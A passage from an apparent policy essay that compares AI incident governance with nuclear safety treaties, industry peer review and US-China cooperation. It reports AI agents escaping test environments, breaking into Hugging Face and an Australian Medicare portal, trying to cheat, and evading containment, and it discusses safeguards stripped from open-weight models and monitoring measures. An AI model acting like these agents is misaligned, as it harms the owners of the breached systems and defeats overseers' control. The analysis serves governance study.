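OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can remove the file from its website, but people who already have copies can keep them and strip out the safeguards. Unlike caesium, the copies do not decay, although defences improve and newer models make them less remarkable.

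Open-weight models are the closest thing AI has to fallout, because they spread across borders and stay there. Unlike fallout, though, they cause harm only when someone runs them. Fakti's *AI companies are preparing for a possible catastrophic crisis* describes a hacker who used models developed in China to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. He also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for ways to sell the data. A nuclear specialist would call this a security problem, not a safety problem. The case also shows that keeping a model on the developer's servers does not rule out misuse.

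American and Chinese models differ in how readily they help with misuse. When the American testing centre asked for help with hacking and online scams, a DeepSeek model complied with every request, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them (CNAS, 2026). CNAS argues that Chinese AI threatens American security, and the centre had been instructed to look for weaknesses in rivals' models, so both had a reason to stress the contrast.

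Safeguards can also hinder the victim of an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) uses the episode to argue against classifying models as safe or dangerous by country of origin. A ban on Chinese models would have stopped an American company from using one to defend itself against an American accident.

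Open-weight models would also be harder to regulate by treaty than reactor accidents because developers publish them deliberately. No state gained anything from Chernobyl's fallout, but developers who publish their models gain users and influence, and many people who download them benefit too, as Hugging Face did. One side would therefore give up much more than the other in an agreement to stop publication. It would also be hard to decide which government should warn of an accident when a model comes from one country, its user lives in a second and the victim is in a third.

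### Warnings of an "AI Chernobyl"

People who predict an AI Chernobyl mean different things by it, and some fear the public's reaction. CNAS's 2025 paper cited statistical analysis that associated Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide and found that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge made a similar point about the burning of the Hindenburg in 1937, which he said made airships a dead technology. Futurism's *Blast Radius* quotes him and relays a report by The Economist that AI leaders were worried about such an event.

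Hinton's comparison to Chernobyl is about the scale of the harm. According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, he has in mind an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, or an outage that stops the financial system for a week. CNAS wants to prevent such a disaster for the industry's sake. Hinton thinks it would be terrible but might force governments to pay attention. He wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration that would make companies show their models' benefits outweigh the harms before release. Kennedy (2026) reports his latest warning in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

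The nuclear figures probably overstate what one accident can do to a technology. American orders had nearly stopped before Three Mile Island, so some of the later fall would have happened anyway. Aeroplanes and coal could also readily replace airships and reactors. After a plane crash, passengers may avoid one airline or model of aircraft, but they keep flying. If a government restricted its own AI companies after a disaster, many customers would probably switch to foreign or downloadable models instead of giving up AI. That might hurt one country's industry and help its rival's, which would create a very different incentive from the one that brought Soviet and American operators together.

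Small accidents have not yet done the industry much visible harm. By November 2026 Anthropic had sold shares to the public, although it had disclosed several break-ins and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was known for dire predictions about AI.

Executives seem to believe that a large accident would hurt them all. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies were preparing for one. According to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, several industry insiders expected a major incident, most likely a cyberattack, within six to twelve months. They thought the public would turn against AI in general and against its best-known leaders, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. OpenAI said its exercises prepare for scenarios it does not treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

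Much of this planning is about what happens after the accident. Executives want to brief Congress early to gain some influence over the laws an angry public would demand, which might include a pause in advanced development or a ban on superintelligence. A shared reputation gave reactor operators a reason to inspect one another's plants, but it can also give AI companies a reason to lobby together.

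### Rivals for the same customers

Most reactor operators had captive customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses, and a business that loses confidence in one can quickly switch to the other. So an accident at one is partly bad news for the other and partly a sales opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described the companies' leaders as in "warring camps" over how their products would affect office jobs.

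Speed also matters more in AI than in nuclear power. An AI developer that pauses for a month may lose customers for good, whereas an operator that shut a reactor for an extra month of maintenance lost a month's sales. Two days after publishing its findings on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public and, Fortune reported, were struggling to balance safety research against the need to win over software developers.

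Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI nevertheless founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop safety practices together, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying abilities in their models. The Forum is AI developers' closest equivalent to WANO, but it does not send engineers into its members' laboratories. Its founders are also all American, whereas WANO's founders thought their association would not serve its purpose without the Soviet Union.

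In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and external auditors, according to the Associated Press.

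These steps came within three months of the Hugging Face attack, faster than the American utilities moved after Three Mile Island. But they are much easier to abandon, because the utilities created a permanent inspecting body, while the AI companies have so far made promises that each can interpret for itself. Even promises to the government may not last, since CNAS (2025) expected voluntary information-sharing to become inadequate as companies have more to lose by being transparent.

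### Could AI developers review one another?

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best guide to how outside review might work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one colleague from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the events leading up to the breach began in May, and it could redact their report. The 91-page report was public, whereas WANO does not give its reports to people who live near the nuclear plants it reviews.

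A WANO team is several times larger, spends about twice as long at the plant and returns two years later. It also arrives before anything has gone wrong. METR has since asked for much deeper access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved in an incident, what safeguards were running, and whether particular training runs had taught the model to misbehave. A full inquiry could take months.

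METR's review was not a peer review in the nuclear sense, because its staff are researchers who do not work for a competitor. Nuclear reviewers are useful because they run similar plants and know how people cut corners. The people who know most about running AI agents at scale work for a few companies, and a reviewer from Anthropic who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn a lot that Anthropic would like to know. An AI association could follow INPO, the American operators' institute, and employ permanent staff, who might have to agree not to join a competitor for a year or two after leaving.

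It could also begin with a narrow subject. The attack on Hugging Face resulted mainly from failures to contain agents, monitor them and respond quickly. In October CERT-In advised developers to let agents connect only to what a task requires, to stop a run automatically if an agent contacts outside systems, and to give an independent operator authority to end a run. A reviewer could check all three measures without learning how the company trains its models. Finding out why the agents tried to cheat would be much more sensitive, because the answer lies in the training.

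The chemical industry is a discouraging precedent for review among competitors. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme, which American firms joined from 1988. It relied on shared principles and at first had no effective penalties or outside checks. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Some of the worst polluters had presumably joined to improve their reputations.

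INPO avoided this partly because the regulator and the industry's insurer backed it. American reactor owners must also help pay for one another's worst accidents. A law that put AI developers under the same duty would give them a common stake in safety, which competition weakens. But it would make careful companies pay for the mistakes of careless ones, and it would not apply to developers abroad.

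Competition law limits some kinds of cooperation more than others. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected that defence. A joint promise by AI companies to delay new models could fail for the same reason. European law can be as strict. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

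Reviews of how companies contain their agents would be much safer legally than coordinating the pace of progress, provided that reviewers kept away from prices, customers and release dates. The American competition authorities said in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies therefore faces little legal difficulty, but his proposal to coordinate the pace of progress probably needs the government's help.

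Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can already sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors that gives them a defence against antitrust claims, as the government did for medical suppliers during the pandemic in 2020. The president must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defence. The quickest lawful way for American companies to slow down together may therefore be for the government to declare AI a possible threat to national defence, but Chinese developers could hardly join an agreement on those terms.

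## Can AI safety knowledge be shared without strengthening a rival?

Even if competition law allowed AI developers to inspect one another's work, their governments might object. American and Chinese officials would each want to know what the other country's engineers could do with the knowledge besides prevent accidents. The answer depends on separability, or how far people can share safety knowledge without also passing on military or commercial advantage. Separability varies a great deal even within nuclear technology.

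### Emergency cooling and warhead locks

An emergency cooling system pumps water into a reactor core when a pipe breaks and the normal supply drains out. Its designers need to know how fast the water will escape, how hot the fuel will get, and whether steam will hold back the new water. An engineer who explains this to a foreign colleague makes the colleague's reactor less likely to melt. The colleague might apply some of it to a submarine reactor, but learns almost nothing about building a warhead. Much of this knowledge was already public. In 1972 and 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission and its critics argued over emergency cooling at public hearings that lasted more than a year and filled over 22,000 pages of transcript.

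American policy towards China treated safety cooperation separately from reactor sales. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission signed a safety agreement with China in 1981, but American companies could not sell reactors there until another agreement took effect in 1998. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) lists civil nuclear safety among the subjects on which the two countries began to cooperate after their political opening in the early 1970s. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that China was a latecomer and eager to learn, while the United States led in every field.

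A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. Explaining the basic idea reveals little, but explaining how a good lock works reveals much more. A thief with tools and time can cut around a lock on the outside of a weapon, so American engineers later put the locks deep inside the warhead. To explain why nobody can bypass such a lock, an engineer has to describe how the firing signal reaches the detonators, which is part of the bomb's design. The explanation might also help the listener defeat American locks.

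Advice on preventing accidental explosions is even harder to separate from weapon design. American designers must show that if a plane crash set off a warhead's conventional explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT would be below one in a million. Nobody can check whether a rival's warhead meets that standard without detailed knowledge of its plutonium core and the explosive around it.

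### What the United States shared with its rivals

In his 2024 study *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes the success or failure of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology to the technology's complexity and the trust between the two sides. According to Hatz, complexity and trust are connected because scientists who share complex technology have to work closely together and risk exposing secrets. Some of what they have to share is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. Ding calls "robust technical cooperation" crucial to building the necessary trust, as quoted in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*.

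In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, used a public speech to describe American precautions against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. Drawing on Ding's study, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent such use, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It could do so because both sides wanted to prevent accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

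By the 1990s warhead safety was much more complex, but American and Russian weapons scientists had begun to get to know one another. In 1988 each side had measured the yield of a nuclear test at the other's test site. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to share information on the safety and security of warheads. The exchanges continued for about a decade and dealt mostly with storage, transport and monitoring, not design. The United States also supplied armoured blankets and stronger rail cars for moving warheads. These protected a weapon from the outside, so the Americans could supply them without knowing what was inside it.

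China received less help. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided against sharing PALs with it, fearing that Chinese engineers would learn too much about American weapons. From 1994 American and Chinese laboratories worked together on guarding and tracking nuclear material, a less sensitive subject, and in 1998 they demonstrated their methods in Beijing. The following year a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended.

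Ding's explanation fits these episodes, but trust is hard to separate from need. Russia could not afford to guard its weapons properly in the 1990s, and the United States feared that thieves would get hold of them, so both governments had strong reasons to cooperate whatever their scientists thought of one another. Russia was also no longer an enemy in the way the Soviet Union had been. In the Chinese case, good relations between laboratories could not protect the programme from an accusation in Congress. The argument is also somewhat circular if cooperation requires trust and trust comes from cooperation. The Americans and Russians seem to have avoided this problem by starting with a limited task, the 1988 measurements.

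Hatz notes that Ding's findings also bear on proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI", locks that would stop unauthorised people from using a dangerous model. A password on a company's server is about as simple as an early Permissive Action Link (PAL). A lock that still worked on a downloaded copy would be more like the later, more complex PALs, but so far users have been able to remove such safeguards.

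### What sharing AI safety work would reveal

Bucknall and colleagues identified four risks a government takes when it cooperates with a rival on AI safety. The work might make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It might expose secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid. It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use. The table shows how they rated four areas of work against these risks.

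| Area of work | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
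| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings are judgements based on the literature, not measurements. One of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, so the group probably started out sympathetic to cooperation.

Incident reports come under protocols because governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about it. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that never reach the press. A report that an agent escaped its test environment by using an exposed password lets a rival check its own systems for the same fault without teaching it how to train an agent. But the report also reveals where the developer was weak, which is why software companies usually fix a fault before they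 describe it. That delay is harmless in a report meant to teach others, but a warning has to go out while the fault may still be unfixed.

Protocols score well partly because they record what everyone already knows, so agreeing on them may not teach either side much. Bucknall and colleagues also include standards for protecting a model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft. They suggest that countries could agree on general methods while keeping their own security arrangements confidential. Such an agreement could be harder to reach than one on guarding warheads. The United States did not want to steal Russian bombs, but American and Chinese intelligence agencies may well want each other's best models, and neither would gain from making the other's harder to steal.

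Verification means checking a claim that a developer or government has made, for example that it used a certain amount of computing power to train a model. The checker only needs to confirm or refute the claim, which limits what it can learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let others fly unarmed observation planes over their territory, using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The treaty shows that rivals can restrict what an inspector sees, but this did not protect it from political disputes, and the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

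A rival that helps build a verification tool could secretly weaken it in order to cheat later. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the US National Security Agency had put a weakness into an encryption standard that other countries had also adopted. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find faults. A good precedent is the encryption that now protects most online banking, which came from a public contest that two Belgians won in 2000 after specialists around the world had tried to break the entries.

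Reliable tools for verifying AI systems mostly do not exist yet. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), countries would have to solve several technical problems before they could show one another that their AI systems have particular properties. One is that people can still trick AI systems with specially designed inputs. For now, then, rivals could share verification research more than working tools.

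Evaluations reveal more, because testing how dangerous a model is requires getting the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques for doing this can improve any model. In a 2022 experiment, adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised one model's score from 18 to 79 per cent. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into their products. Tests for dangerous abilities also require expert knowledge of weapons or hacking, and a government that wanted a model with those abilities could use the tests to measure its progress.

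Rivals could still cooperate on tests that do not involve such knowledge, such as whether a model invents facts or works equally well in Chinese and English. They could also share testing software, as Britain's institute has done by publishing Inspect for anyone to use. Some researchers have built prototypes of secure environments in which a tester can test a model without revealing the questions to its developer.

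Governments may not start with the subjects that are safest to share. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected American and Chinese officials to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Advice on when to test a model and who should approve its release would be close to sharing a safety protocol, but advice on how to draw out its most dangerous abilities would be much closer to sharing the design of a warhead lock.

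*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends that rivals cooperate on certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this list, so it is not independent support for their view. It also compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. That comparison fits American companies better than it fits the United States and China, because Boeing and Airbus are based in allied countries.

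### Safer models are also more useful

The main objection to sharing safety methods is that the same methods make AI more useful, including to an army. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to teach AI systems what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size without this training. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

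Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they did not include training methods in the four areas they rated. Their conclusion that rivals can cooperate safely on protocols and verification therefore does not cover the research that would do most to make the models themselves safer.

The objection is strongest for AI agents. A general has good reason not to use an agent that might ignore its orders, and a rival that taught his engineers to make agents obedient would remove that reason. According to Hatz, a 2022 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues also shows that investing in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

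The United States and China now seem closely matched. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, in a ranking based on users' votes. With a gap that small, even modest help could change who is ahead, but the small gap also suggests that each side already knows most of what the other could teach it.

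Nuclear safety work had a similar side effect, but it did not matter much. American power stations became safer and produced far more electricity in the same years, yet nobody in Washington worried that advice on cooling pumps would help the Soviet Union generate more power.

People who favour sharing reply that some safety work can be separated from the rest. The systems that monitor and stop an agent are separate from the agent itself, and Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could test these systems together without the same risks as testing models. This argument is good on protecting secrets but weaker on whether the shared work would strengthen a rival, because a company or an army will give an agent more important work once it can stop the agent reliably.

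Another reply is that withholding safety methods may not gain much time. Hatz describes a 2022 study in which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found that Soviet spying had undermined the secrecy of the wartime bomb project. Ord expects the main ideas of a secret AI programme to leak at a similar rate. The inventors of human feedback training published their method, and Chinese developers use it too.

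Governments therefore have to decide whether they fear a rival's accidents more than its competence. The break-ins of 2026, which nobody ordered, are a reason to fear accidents. But a government that expects its rival to use AI agents in a war would prefer those agents to be unreliable. It makes sense for either kind of government to share a description of a containment failure, but only for one that mainly fears accidents to share a better way to train obedient agents.

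### What American and Chinese researchers already share

American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to a 2022 survey that Bucknall and colleagues cite. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers, though most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author. The complete data end in 2022, so they do not show how later tension between the two governments has affected this work.

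Companies have exchanged knowledge too. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there found a way to train much deeper neural networks, which developers around the world adopted. The laboratory also trained people who later led Chinese AI companies. Researchers who want to continue exchanges and American officials who want to limit them could both cite the laboratory's record.

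Western and Chinese academics have met to discuss safety at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, and their 2024 meeting in Venice proposed verification as a subject for joint research. Researchers nominated by about 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the first international scientific report on AI safety that same year. A Chinese government think tank has also published voluntary safety commitments, signed by 17 companies, that partly resemble those of Western developers.

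Trade restrictions are making practical cooperation harder. At an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, in November 2026, Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a United Nations telecommunications initiative on AI agents, called for Chinese, American and European companies to work together on protocols and safeguards for agents, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper also reported that the US government had just ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, though Microsoft still offered one of the company's models to customers.

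Researchers who want to cooperate usually have to check whether their partners have military links or appear on a sanctions list. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these requirements address the specifics of a technology. A researcher could therefore pass every check and still describe a technique that makes a rival's models much more capable. Another might have to give up a harmless project because of a partner's employer.

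Ding's argument about tacit knowledge suggests that the AI dialogues are also limited by who takes part. The Americans and Russians who met in the 1990s worked at the laboratories that designed the warheads, and knew from experience how they were stored and moved. Most of the scientists in the AI dialogues are academics, while the engineers who know why an agent escaped its test environment work for companies. The dialogues can help establish which subjects are safe to discuss, but the two sides could not learn much from each other's accidents unless the companies sent those engineers.

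## Could an AI agreement be confined to safety?

Engineers from AI companies have mostly been absent from the dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, and until recently governments were absent too. American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not meet on the subject again until September 2026. They then agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which is the nearest thing AI has to the Early Notification Convention of 1986. How closely it resembles the convention depends on what they have promised and on whether they can discuss accidents without also bargaining over chips, trade and war.

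### What the two governments agreed

The September meeting took place in the United States a few days before Xi Jinping's summit with Donald Trump in Washington. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Both men also lead their countries' trade talks, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the AI meeting was part of the eighth round. Unlike reactor safety in 1986, AI safety has no negotiators of its own yet. If a tariff dispute stopped the trade talks, the AI dialogue would probably stop too. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

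ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel "for SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference in wording doesn't matter while American law gives both terms the same meaning, but Trump has asked for a new legal definition of super intelligence. If that definition covered only the most capable agents, the two governments could disagree in good faith about which incidents the channel was for.

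The channel was still unfinished in November. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" it so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, in the words of Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) called the channel "proposed". On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. They set their next dialogue for 27 November, and neither had announced by then that the channel was open.

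Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had endorsed a narrower principle, that humans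 should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In 1986 governments agreed to binding duties on reactor accidents but left weapons to voluntary promises. In November 2026 the most specific commitment an American official reported was about the armed forces, while the arrangement for accidents still had no published rules.

In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese organisations' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but also that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The talks continued despite the chip dispute, much as the drafting in Vienna continued despite the arms disputes of 1986.

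### Comparing the channel with the 1986 treaty

The table compares the channel with the Early Notification Convention and with the telephone line between the American and Chinese defence ministries.

| | Early Notification Convention | US-China AI incident channel | US-China military hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely release that could matter to another state's radiological safety | A "serious" incident, not defined | Either side decides to call |
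| Recipients | The IAEA and every state that may be affected | The other government | The other defence ministry |
| Required data | Eight kinds of information, with updates | None published | None |
| Exclusions | Nuclear weapons | None published | None stated |
| Legal force | Binding treaty without penalties | Parallel political announcements | Political arrangement, which Beijing suspended in 2022 |

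Both the convention and the channel leave the responsible government to judge whether an event is serious enough to report, but the drafters of the 1986 convention at least specified that it should judge the effect on another state. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what notice each side would owe. A threshold matters because AI incidents are common. One count based on the OECD's monitor rose from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Most had nothing to do with relations between states, and if officials tried to pass on all of them, the messages would soon go unread.

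The biggest difference may be who is informed. The AI channel connects only two governments, so India and Australia, whose systems AI agents entered in 2026, would not be informed through it.

Nobody has published a list of what an AI warning should contain. By analogy with the convention's eight items, it might give the time of the incident, the developer and model, how the agent escaped, the systems it reached, any passwords it took, whether copies are still running, and what the developer has done to stop them. Most of this would help the other side protect itself. Governments would probably be slowest to share how the agent escaped, at least until the developer had fixed the fault.

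The channel has no published exclusions, probably because no one has yet defined its scope. Neither government seems likely to use it to report an accident with its intelligence agencies' hacking agents, though the other side would most want to hear about that kind of accident. Without a common text, the two countries have nothing to ratify and could not accuse each other of breaking a particular clause.

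### A warning system or a hotline?

The channel is structured much more like a hotline than a notification treaty, because it connects two governments and each decides for itself when to use it. But the purpose Bessent described matches that of a notification treaty, which is to let the country responsible for an accident warn the country it may harm.

A hotline lets a government ask the other side about something alarming it has noticed, while a notification duty requires the responsible government to speak before anyone asks. A hotline that relied on the victim to call would not have helped the Indian organisations, because they had not noticed the intrusions.

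Hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. Beijing suspended the military line in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 Chinese officials would not take American calls about the Chinese balloon that had drifted over the United States. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the military line but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The China scholar Carla Freeman, quoted in the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, argues that no Chinese official wants to speak to Washington until the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The attack on Hugging Face peaked and ended within three days, so a reply that slow could come after a similar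 attack was over.

The Chinese and American militaries have a separate group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. It was the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea.

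Having two channels for the same kind of event could cause trouble. Suppose officials in a Chinese ministry found an American AI agent in their network. Complaining through the trade officials' channel would mean treating it as an accident, and calling the Pentagon would mean treating it as a possible attack. The officials would have to choose before they knew which it was.

The US-Soviet agreement of September 1971 on unexplained nuclear incidents may be a better Cold War model for the AI channel. Both are bilateral and meant to stop an accident from starting a war, but the 1971 agreement also obliged the side with the problem to tell the other without waiting to be asked, which the AI channel so far does not.

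### What a government does not know

A government can only share information it has. This was a small problem in 1986, because the Soviet state owned its reactors and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required American operators to report an emergency within an hour of declaring one.

No federal law or regulation makes American AI developers report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government, as Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the policy researcher Simon Hedlin point out in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but not to tell a regulator about them or to meet any deadline. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on the question but is not a regulator.

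Some states have gone further. A California law of 2025 gives the largest developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. But losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if someone is killed or injured, which did not happen in any of the known break-ins of 2026.

China's government has plenty of power over technology companies, and its Cyberspace Administration recently called for safety testing and for safeguards against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin write that oversight is split among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill they need. Many of the best specialists work in private institutes, which have no right to see a company's most advanced models or its internal logs. Chinese officials could probably order a company to explain an incident, but they might not know that one had happened.

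Lee and Hedlin want binding rules on testing and properly independent auditors in the United States, and a clearer division of work among China's agencies. They think binding and verifiable agreements between the two governments will take a long time, and that domestic reform should not wait for them. Early domestic reform also matters for the warning channel, because if American companies could keep incidents to themselves while Chinese companies could not, Beijing would send warnings and receive few.

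### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. If the United States and Australia had both belonged to an AI treaty copied from the Early Notification Convention, the duty to notify would have depended on whether the incident had "safety significance for another State".

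The duty would fall on the United States. The 1986 convention covers the activities of companies under a state's jurisdiction as well as the state's own, so the duty would apply wherever OpenAI's servers were, even though no official was involved in the test.

American officials would then have to decide whether the entry was significant. If the agent saw only statistics about the health system, they could argue that it was not, just as Russia could have argued that the ruthenium cloud of 2017 was harmless abroad. Australian officials would disagree, because an agent that could enter one government site might have entered others. Judging events by their harm works for radiation, where a small dose is nearly harmless, but works badly for intrusions, because even a trivial one may reveal a security weakness. A better trigger for AI would be the type of event, such as any unauthorised entry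 by an agent into another government's systems.

Under the 1986 treaty, a government must notify "forthwith", but only once it knows of an accident. OpenAI had no federal duty to tell Washington, so the United States could have stayed silent from June to September without breaking the treaty. A domestic reporting law would close that gap only if the company knew, and OpenAI did not know at first that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own. A treaty on AI accidents would therefore need a duty to monitor agents. The drafters of the 1986 treaty could take monitoring for granted because reactors have control rooms.

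With a warning in June, Australia would have known when the agent got in, by what route, and what it had read. Australian technicians could have closed the route that day and searched their records for other visits. Organisations often delete such records after a few months, so some of the evidence may have been gone by September. Under the convention's rules, Washington would also have told a central body, which could have alerted other governments that ran similar websites.

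In practice, the company simply told the Australian government and apologised, and no treaty was involved. Between allies, a national law requiring foreign developers to report directly to the affected government might work faster than a chain of officials. It would work less well between rivals, because a Chinese ministry that received such a report from an American company would want to know whether the US government stood behind it.

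### Copying the IAEA

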